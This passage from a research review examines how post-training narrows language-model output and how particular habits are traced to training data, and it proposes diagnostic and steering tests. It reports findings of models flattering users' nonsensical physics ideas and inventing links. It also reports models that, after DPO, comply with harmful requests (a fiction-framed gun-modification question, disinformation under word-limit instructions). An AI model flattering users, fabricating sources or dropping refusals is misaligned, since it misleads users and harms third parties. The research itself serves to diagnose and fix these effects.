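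The largest collapse that Liu measured was in Qwen3-14B, but researchers can't tell which stage caused it because the model's developer has not released an SFT-only checkpoint. Most of the models that researchers can study stage by stage are also small. Springer, Advani and colleagues found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that SFT's trade-off between following instructions and preserving variety gets worse as models grow, so results from models with seven or eight billion parameters may understate the loss in larger ones.

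These lineages all used DPO rather than RLHF in their preference stages, so Kirk and colleagues' controlled experiment on summaries remains better evidence about RLHF.

### A study that found no significant effect

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that RLHF does not worsen the typical style of AI writing. The study states a total of 17 models, which includes 13 existing ones and, apparently, four small ones trained for a separate experiment. It compares how often 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in the models' writing and in large collections of existing text. A ratio of 1 means that a model uses a feature as often as the reference text does.

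Four of the comparisons were between a base model and a finished assistant:

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra infers from the high p-values that alignment training doesn't worsen the style. But high p-values don't establish that there was no effect, and in three of the four pairs the average more than doubled. The test was also unlikely to detect a change, because a few extreme features dominate the averages. The OLMo assistant used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, and headers alone account for more than 80% of its average.

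Even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of RLHF, because the study never compares an SFT model with the same model after RLHF. The Mistral pair also compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 assistant. The ratios measure how often a feature appears, not how much answers to the same prompt differ, so a model could use twice as many bullet points and still give different advice in each of ten answers.

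Some stylistic habits may begin before post-training. Of the 13 models in the study, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" most heavily.

### Chat templates

An assistant normally receives a prompt inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. Base models usually have not learned to use these markers, so researchers often give them plain text. Comparing a base model with an SFT model can therefore mean comparing two prompt formats as well as two stages of training.

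In the OLMo 2 study, Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare prompt but used a chat template for every later stage, so some of the large drop at SFT could come from the template. The later drop at DPO doesn't have this problem, because the checkpoints before and after DPO both received templates.

Prompt format can greatly affect how varied a model's output is. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues which found that chat templates themselves reduce variety. Janus had noticed something similar with text-davinci-002. The model's choices were fairly even when a prompt imitated a Python program printing a random number, but much less even when the same code was placed inside a chat.

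Base models are sensitive to prompt format too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which uses 120 pairs of base and aligned models, tested several ways of asking for a decision. Base models put about 90% of the next-token probability on the possible decisions when the prompt ended with a structured pattern to complete, but less than 10% when the ending was unstructured. A researcher who used an unstructured ending might mistake the base model's uncertainty about what kind of text comes next for variety.

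A simple check is to run the SFT model with and without its template. If most of the missing variety returns when the template is removed, the model can still produce varied answers but the template suppresses them. Researchers would also need to check the quality of those answers, as with the summaries written without reasoning, because an SFT model may write worse answers in a format it did not see in training.

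### Separating the method from the data

A developer who wants to preserve variety needs to know whether to change the training method or the data. Existing lineages rarely answer this, because the two usually change together from one stage to the next. An experiment could separate them by varying one at a time:

1. Train two copies of one base model with SFT on the same prompts, with answers from two models in one dataset and from many models in the other. Any consistent difference between the copies then comes from the answers.
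2. Take one of the resulting checkpoints and train one copy with DPO and another with RLHF, using the same human preference pairs. This tests the method.
3. Replace the human labels on those pairs with AI labels based on written principles, and repeat the RLHF run. This tests the source of the judgements.

Each run would need several random seeds, and the tests would have to use the same prompts, format and sampling settings. The researchers should also compare models of similar quality. Otherwise a method could appear to preserve variety only because it changed the model less, as may be true of RL-Zero.

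Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) have already done part of the first comparison in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They fine-tuned models on AI-written data from different numbers of sources and found that more diverse sources can reduce the loss of variety. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for the steep drop in the Think line, but it doesn't show how much of that drop came from having only two sources.

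None of the stage-by-stage studies above includes a model trained with Constitutional AI. For the original version of the method, a full comparison would need the base model, the assistant trained with RLHF for helpfulness, the SFT model trained on that assistant's revised answers, and the final model after reinforcement learning. The RLHF assistant is needed because any variety RLHF removed from it could also be missing from its revised answers, and the SFT model would then show a loss that the written principles did not cause.

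Of the model pairs that Murthy and colleagues tested, OpenChat and Starling are the closest to Constitutional AI, because Starling's developers used reinforcement learning on AI preferences. OpenChat had already gone through a round of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, so comparing it with Starling measures only what the second round added.

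## Tracing one habit to the reward or data behind it

Comparing training stages can show that a habit appeared during DPO. To remove the habit, a developer also needs to know which reward, or which of several hundred thousand preference pairs, produced it. Four lines of research have tried to trace individual habits that far back, with methods ranging from counting words in training data to planting habits on purpose and retraining models on edited data.

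### A lighthouse in half the stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four small models five plain story prompts, such as "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% "keeper" and 26.5% the name "Elias". 88.3% contained at least one of 11 such words.

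They then looked for the source of the habit by comparing how often "Elias" occurred in different texts. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, 2.7 times in a collection of recent novels, 4.0 times in the fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data, and 52.7 times in the stories in its post-training data. The post-training stories are the most likely of these three possible sources, but the models used the name 46 times as often as those stories did. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words.

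| Training stage | Stories in the data | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain why they dominate. They suggest that training may favour the lighthouse stories as the safest available, since many others feature copyrighted characters or adult content. They did not test this.

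The share of all stories may also be the wrong figure to compare. About three-quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and many are fan fiction. Someone who asks for a story about particular cartoon characters is unlikely to get one about Elias. The answers to open requests like "Write a story" matter more, and the 11 words could be much more common in those.

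For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. If 8% of the rejected stories contain the same words, the pairs may not train the model to favor them. But even a mild preference could be enough to produce the habit. Suppose a model uses one of the words in 10.9% of its stories, and 60% of raters prefer those stories. By the formula for the ideal target, at β = 0.1 the share would rise to about 88%. The 60% is invented, so the closeness to the observed figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a habit can become dominant even when examples of it are rare.

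The study changed nothing in training, so it can't identify a cause. Olmo's data also can't directly explain the lighthouses in Claude's stories, and Anthropic does not publish its training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, which overstates what the study established.

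### "Delve" and other overused words

Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. Juzek and Ward then considered possible causes one at a time. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pre-training text is an unlikely source. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English.

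Human feedback remained a possible cause, but a first experiment did not confirm it. Participants in India showed no overall preference for abstracts containing the words and tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward had told ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first gave the opening halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and compared the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Next, they had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any version that contained "delve" or another notorious AI word. They then paired the version of an abstract richest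 in words like "nuanced" and "underscore" with the version that had the fewest, and kept 30 pairs of matched length.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 judgements after removing careless ones. The word-heavy version won 52.4% of the time. This was unlikely to be chance according to a simple statistical test, but that test treats every judgement as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and they take it as confirmation. However, the test they report compares the share with 0% when it should be compared with 50%. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

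When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out. If so, raters who worked before people associated it with AI could have reacted differently.

The small preference doesn't rule out the explanation. A 52.4% majority would multiply the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. Juzek and Ward had no SFT-only version of the tuned Llama model to test, which is a bigger gap because the model had gone through both SFT and DPO. They also didn't train a model on their participants' choices to see whether it would pick up the words.

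*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is about language models' overuse of a figure of speech in which a writer says something and at once corrects it for emphasis. It calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the overuse, but acknowledges that this extends a finding about words to a whole construction and that its data include no base model. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a later study by Juzek, in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages studied. Feedback given mostly in English could have this effect if the model learned a preference for the idea, but so could something in the pre-training text.

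### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. OpenAI could examine its own rewards and the answers its models wrote during training, which outsiders usually can't see. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase looked harmless until a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

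The first clue came from counting goblin mentions separately for each setting. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its average response contained about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere.

Those instructions might have been enough to explain the goblin mentions, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them, because they kept growing from one release to the next. It compared reinforcement learning answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But answers with goblins may also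 have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. OpenAI also did not publish how much higher the creature answers scored.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions also grew without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers, they might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because some model-written answers become SFT examples for later training. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

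OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This confirms that the personality setting brought out the habit, but it is weak evidence of how the model learned it, because removing a setting doesn't retrain the model. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence, because it never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without it. We would expect this if the habit had passed into the training data.

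OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI has not published a comparison of two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward. There is good evidence that this reward encouraged goblins, but we don't know how much of the habit came from the reward and how much came from the recycled examples.

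### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to find such habits before training. They studied Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo 3, and ran most of their tests on a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

Their method passes both answers in each pair through the model they are about to train. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each responds to something recognisable, such as an apology or a table. The researchers group related features into clusters. For each pair and each cluster of n features, they calculate

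u = (1/n) × Σ (c_g − r_g), over the features g in the cluster

Here c_g is 1 if feature g is active on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens and 0 otherwise, and r_g is defined the same way for the rejected answer. Suppose a cluster has ten features related to refusing. If two are active in the chosen answer and seven in the rejected one, u is −0.5, so this pair would push the model away from refusing.

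They then sort the pairs into groups by subject, ignoring which answer was chosen, and subtract the average u outside a group from the average inside it. This removes patterns common to the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen answers are usually longer, they will activate more features of every kind. The researchers also discard any result that changes direction between two halves of the data.

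To check the predictions, they ran DPO and measured how often each cluster appeared in the model's own answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, and its R² was only 0.58. Many of these prompt groups each make up about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci, so neither figure shows how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar requests.

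One prediction was that DPO would weaken refusals. In some Dolci pairs, the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, often because the request is framed as fiction. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a user asks how a character in a thriller might make a Glock pistol fully automatic. The SFT model declines, but the DPO model tries to comply. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests and also fewer harmless ones.

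The method also found habits that people would be unlikely to think of testing for. Some pairs trained the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Others trained it to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost none of those links were real. One group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, accepts in its own published account of the findings that Dolci examples caused part of the loss of refusals. *Where do LLM values come from*, a project from the MATS research programme, found a similar pattern in the official Olmo 3 model, where SFT strengthened the values associated with safety and DPO weakened them. The project also tried to predict changes in 265 values from the average direction of the training data. Its predictions were better than chance, but the researchers call their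 overall results somewhat inconclusive.

### Planting a habit on purpose

A prediction can be accurate even if something else causes the change, so Bhalla and colleagues also created habits whose cause they knew. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to show a specific trait. For about 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. The traits included cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and mentioning goblins.

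The goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. This is direct evidence that a small share of the data can create a widespread habit, and it makes the lighthouse result less puzzling. But it doesn't show that preference pairs alone can do this. At the usual settings, the researchers also needed the SFT examples because the starting model hardly ever showed some of the traits. A smaller β and a higher learning rate could have made up for this, but would have somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

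### Four repairs

Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from teaching both the planted habits and the ones they had found in Dolci. They used four kinds of repair:

| Repair | What changes during training | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove pairs, or only the words, that show the habit | Among the best for formatting; removing words worked less well for broad traits |
| Correcting the reward | Subtract points for the habit | The most consistent at restoring refusals, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
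| Steering | Push the model's internal activations towards the habit | Reduced planted habits; for refusals, it worked better on rejected answers than on chosen ones |
| Prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the habit | Reduced planted habits; no consistent benefit for refusals |

Pushing a model towards a habit during training can help prevent it from learning that habit. If a training prompt already asks for goblins, the prompt accounts for the goblins in the chosen answer, and the model is less likely to learn to mention them everywhere. The extra instruction appears only in training, so users never see it. Steering works the same way, except that the push is applied inside the model rather than through the prompt.

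A corrected reward is r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the habit and λ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, the correction goes into the loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(βΔ + λa)

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and a is how much more strongly the chosen answer shows the habit. Each pair pushes the model in proportion to one minus the σ term. At the start of training Δ is zero, so an ordinary pair has a push of 0.5. If the chosen answer mentions goblins much more than the rejected one and λa is 2, the push falls to about 0.12. If both answers mention goblins equally often, a is 0 and the push doesn't change.

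All four repairs depend on separating a habit from everything else in the data, which often fails. Reducing bold text also reduced tables and emoji, since the same answers tend to contain all of them. Of the four habits tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and they were still more common than before DPO. The strange fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered it from the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, so DPO may have been strengthening a habit the model already had.

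### Retraining on edited data

The best evidence that particular data caused a naturally occurring habit comes from another Goodfire experiment, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Both the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request came with a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", the SFT version still refused, but the DPO version often complied.

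The researchers collected 150 prompts of this sort and measured the average difference in internal activations between the compliant answers and the refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request, and the rejected one refused. To find out whether such pairs had caused the habit, they edited the data in three ways and ran DPO again from the same SFT checkpoint.

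| Edit to the preference data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The first result is the easiest to interpret. Removing 8% of the data prevented well over half of the habit without hurting scores for mathematics, following instructions or over-refusal. The researchers also removed pairs at random for comparison. Swapping the labels removes the pairs' original influence but also adds up to 30,000 new examples that favor refusing, so the 78% doesn't measure how much of the habit those pairs caused. Swapping also slightly lowered the mathematics score.

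It is still unclear why the model learned to comply when other pairs taught it to refuse. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer was a refusal, in one case to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. As *Where do LLM values come from* points out, every habit has a most influential training example and one that most strongly discourages it. A developer can use a ranking to decide which examples to examine, but only retraining the model shows whether they mattered.

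### When one habit replaces another

Users of a closed model can't retrain it, so they often try to repair a habit with instructions. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this on the names of fictional characters, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured how often two characters picked at random would share a name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters called i and N is the total number of characters. The advantage of this measure is that it needs no list of overused names, so it also catches new ones.

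Giving the models a list of banned names got rid of Elara and Elias, but the models began repeating other names instead. The share of names that real people have also fell by more than half. Mozo Quesada and colleagues got better results with a program that keeps a record of earlier choices. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and suggests five sets of names, and the program is more likely to pick sets that have come up less often. Averaged across the models, the chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. This method doesn't change the model itself, and the researchers leave open whether a similar approach would vary anything besides names.

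### A working procedure

These cases suggest an order of work for a developer who notices an odd habit:

1. Count the habit with a fixed rule on a fixed set of prompts, at every available checkpoint.
2. Break the count down by setting and type of prompt. This is how OpenAI found the Nerdy personality, and how Goodfire could tie harmful answers to formatting instructions.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt with and without the habit. Check which ones the reward scores higher, and count the habit in both chosen and rejected answers. Search the SFT data too.
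4. Change only the suspected reward or data and retrain from the same checkpoint. For comparison, retrain once with the same amount of data removed at random.
5. Count the habit again, along with related habits, refusals of harmless requests and any new favourites.

Outsiders can usually do only the first two steps with a closed model. With Olmo 3, anyone with enough computing power could do all five, and the lighthouse stories would be a good test case. A researcher could remove the 548 DPO examples whose chosen stories contain one of the 11 words, run DPO again and generate 1,000 stories with the new model. If Elias the lighthouse keeper still appeared in them, the next possible cause to check would be the 2,092 stories in the SFT data that contain one of those words.

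## Testing whether suppressed answers can still be requested

Someone who is tired of stories about Elias and his lighthouse can ask for one set in a car park. If the model writes it well, training has narrowed only its default behaviour. If the new story is still about Elias, training has also made the model harder to steer. Most tests of variety use plain prompts, so they can't distinguish the two problems.

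### Three prompts for one question

Suppose training has made a model recommend a detailed itinerary for every holiday. To find out whether it can still recommend leaving the plans open, a researcher can use three prompts:

1. A neutral prompt asks whether to plan the trip in detail or keep it flexible. The answer shows the model's default.
2. A steering prompt states a principle, such as tolerating uncertainty, and tells the model to answer by it. The answer shows its steerability.
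3. A recognition prompt states the same principle and asks which of the two answers fits it better. Here the model only has to identify the view, not adopt it.

If a model passes the third test but fails the second, it can identify the view but doesn't express it on request, which looks like a refusal. If it fails both, it may no longer be able to tell which answer the view calls for. The researcher should run both tests for each side of the question, because a model that always recommends planning will seem perfectly steerable towards planning. Swapping the order of the options also helps, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

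### Training models to take one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used these prompts to follow models through deliberately one-sided training. They took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each dilemma offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural-value dimension. The six dimensions come from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between countries and include individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a need for clear structure.

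For each dimension, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each side, for twelve runs in total. They held back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, for testing. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

Developers train commercial assistants toward many aims and values at once, and Dierking and colleagues caution that their setup does not describe deployed models. The setup does isolate the effect of a one-sided training signal, because training added nothing else.

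The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 with SFT. The last column gives the results after a later repair, in which the researchers trained the finished models on recognition questions alone.

| Test on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt: picks the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering: follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
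| Recognition: identifies both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 is balanced, 7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the model picked the trained side on nearly every multiple-choice question, even when the prompt said it "MUST follow the decision principle without exception". It did the same on topics it had never seen. On both work and family questions, it picked the trained side 99% of the time by default, and steerability was about 1%. The model had therefore learned a general lean towards one side, not just the answers to particular questions.

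Free-form answers changed less than multiple-choice answers. Although training used only multiple-choice questions, the models' prose also moved well towards the trained side when the prompt was neutral. Steering held up much better. When told to argue for the untrained side, the models scored 5.12 out of 7 at the end of training, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of the midpoint. Shortly before that, they had scored 4.89 in prose while following both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Much of the collapse therefore seems specific to the format used in training. Most users ask for text rather than a letter, so the multiple-choice figures probably overstate what they would notice.

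### Whether the model can't or won't

Dierking and colleagues found that when steering failed, recognition usually failed too. At the end of SFT, Llama failed the recognition test on about nine in ten of the questions on which steering failed. On the remaining tenth, it could identify the requested view but still gave the other, which looked like refusal.

Failing the recognition test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, though. A model that guessed separately for each side would pass on about 25% of the questions, but Llama passed on only 11%, which suggests that it often picked the same option whichever principle it read. It may have learned to choose the trained option in any prompt of this format, whatever the prompt asked. Recognition also isn't strictly necessary for steering. Before training, steering worked on 88% of the questions and recognition on only 76%, so on at least 12%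 of them the model followed both principles without passing the recognition test.

The repair results fit this reading. After a small number of updates on recognition questions, both recognition and steering rose above 90%, while the default mostly stayed where SFT had put it. The model probably still knew what individualism implies and learned to use the stated principle again, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it those implications on topics it had not seen. However, Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the close similarity between the recognition and steering prompts could explain part of the improvement.

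The averages overstate the recovery. In one of the twelve runs, the neutral prompt produced the trained side only 35% of the time, so the repair had largely undone the default. About 13% of the free-form answers were malformed, and in one run 79% were. A developer who wanted both a firm default and good steerability would have to check for both problems.

A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. It used 719 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability. Recognition training still raised both measures to about 65%, well above where the model had started.

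### How the KL penalty affected steering

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model trained with a strong enough penalty can have a nearly uniform default and still give the other view when asked. The figures below use the usual DPO notation, in which β is the penalty strength. Dierking and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so their β of 20 is 0.05 here. At every β they tried, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

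The RLHF results are less consistent. The share of neutral answers on the trained side was essentially unchanged at β = 0.2 (52%), but was 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker (lower β). In free-form answers the order was roughly reversed, with a steering score of 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, and the loss of steerability depended more on how long the model was trained.

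Training had also damaged these models in other ways. At β = 0.1, they gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, and the AI judge marked 31% of their free-form answers as malformed. Each configuration had a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The evidence that a weaker penalty reduces steerability is therefore stronger for DPO than for RLHF.

The researchers also simulated disagreement between raters by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the model trained with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) still took the majority's side in 93% of neutral answers, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it did so in 70%. The reward model fitted to the 75/25 data had learned which side usually won and applied that to nearly every question. An actual training run therefore amplified the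 majority's preference, but each question had only one label, so the experiment doesn't reproduce raters who disagree about the same question.

How much steerability real assistants have lost is a separate question. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen and colleagues, which found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. The comparison covers ordinary post-training as a whole, so it can't show which part caused the loss.

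### Whose opinions tuned models express

Opinion surveys offer another way to test defaults and steering, because they show how real groups of people answered. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's probabilities for the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options,

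alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the alignment is 0.67.

Models tuned on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models were. Alignment fell with every political group between the base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003. The tuned model ended up closer to liberals because alignment with them fell less, from 0.774 to 0.721, than with very conservative people, from 0.772 to 0.661.

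Part of that fall comes from narrowing rather than political slant. If a group splits 55/45 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.55, while one that answers at random scores 0.95. This may be why ada, a much smaller base model, outscored davinci with every political group. At the other extreme, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which turns the dominant view of some groups into a near-unanimous one.

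Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards particular groups, using a previous survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's. Groups that all the models had represented poorly, such as widowed people and those over 65, remained poorly represented. The experiment can't show that RLHF caused the changes, since davinci was not the direct starting point for text-davinci-003.

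Newer models match survey answers better in at least one test. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gave GPT-5 the highest average alignment across countries, 0.862. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4 and two DeepSeek models were close behind, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower. Every model's score still varied considerably between countries. These averages measure default answers, so they don't show whether someone in a poorly matched country could get a more familiar view by asking.

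*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) separates two tasks that research on simulated respondents often conflates. A model can emulate respondents, giving one person's answer at a time, or estimate how a whole population would divide. Many of the studies that found simulated people too alike tested only post-trained models, and mostly on emulation. An estimate gives the whole range of views in a single answer, and asking for a range in this way can also recover variety in creative writing.

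### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt that asks for several answers at once, usually five, each with a probability. One version tells the model to choose only answers whose probability is below 10%, and lowering that limit makes the answers more varied.

The method changes the request so that the most probable response is itself varied. After training with typicality bias, a model's most probable response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke. In the published example, five separate requests all produced the joke about the coffee that got mugged. If the model is asked for five jokes at once, the most probable response is a list, which would normally contain different jokes. Asking for probabilities as well is meant to elicit a spread like the one in the pre-training text. For example, when the researchers asked Claude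 Sonnet 4 for a distribution over US states, its stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of such text.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. The table's main scores come from that paper. The first number is how much the answers varied in meaning, from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is people's average rating of how different two answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

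| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

By the automatic measure, a plain list accounts for between 59% and 89% of the gain in variety, so most of the benefit comes from asking for more than one answer. But people found stories in a plain list hardly more varied than stories requested separately, and noticed a difference only when the list included probabilities. For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the gain.

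The gains extended to other tasks:

- On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, the models gave a wider range of answers and almost all of them were still correct.
- In simulated conversations about giving to charity, donations came closer to those of real participants. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations.
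- Small models trained on 1,000 AI-written mathematics problems averaged 36.1% on three tests when the problems came from this prompt, 34.3% when they came from plain lists and 30.6% when they came from single requests. Without any of this training they averaged 32.8%, so the repetitive problems had made them worse.

The clearest evidence of what remains after post-training comes from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model writing poems. The base model scored 45.4 for variety. With single requests, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 at both stages, so most of the variety that DPO seemed to remove was still available. Verbalized sampling didn't restore the base model's full score, but some of the missing variety may have been unwanted text.

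The researchers found no loss of safety or factual accuracy when they asked models for several answers at once to increase variety. These requests did tend to lower quality, especially in smaller models, and asking for too many answers in one call lowered it further. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions, a plain request for all possible answers did about as well. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities added, while a small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. For a question whose answers form an obvious list, just asking for the list seems sensible.

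Prompting also fails to recover some valid answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with their pre-trained versions, and the same verbalized sampling prompt then produced more of the correct answers.

### Describing a distribution without being able to draw from it

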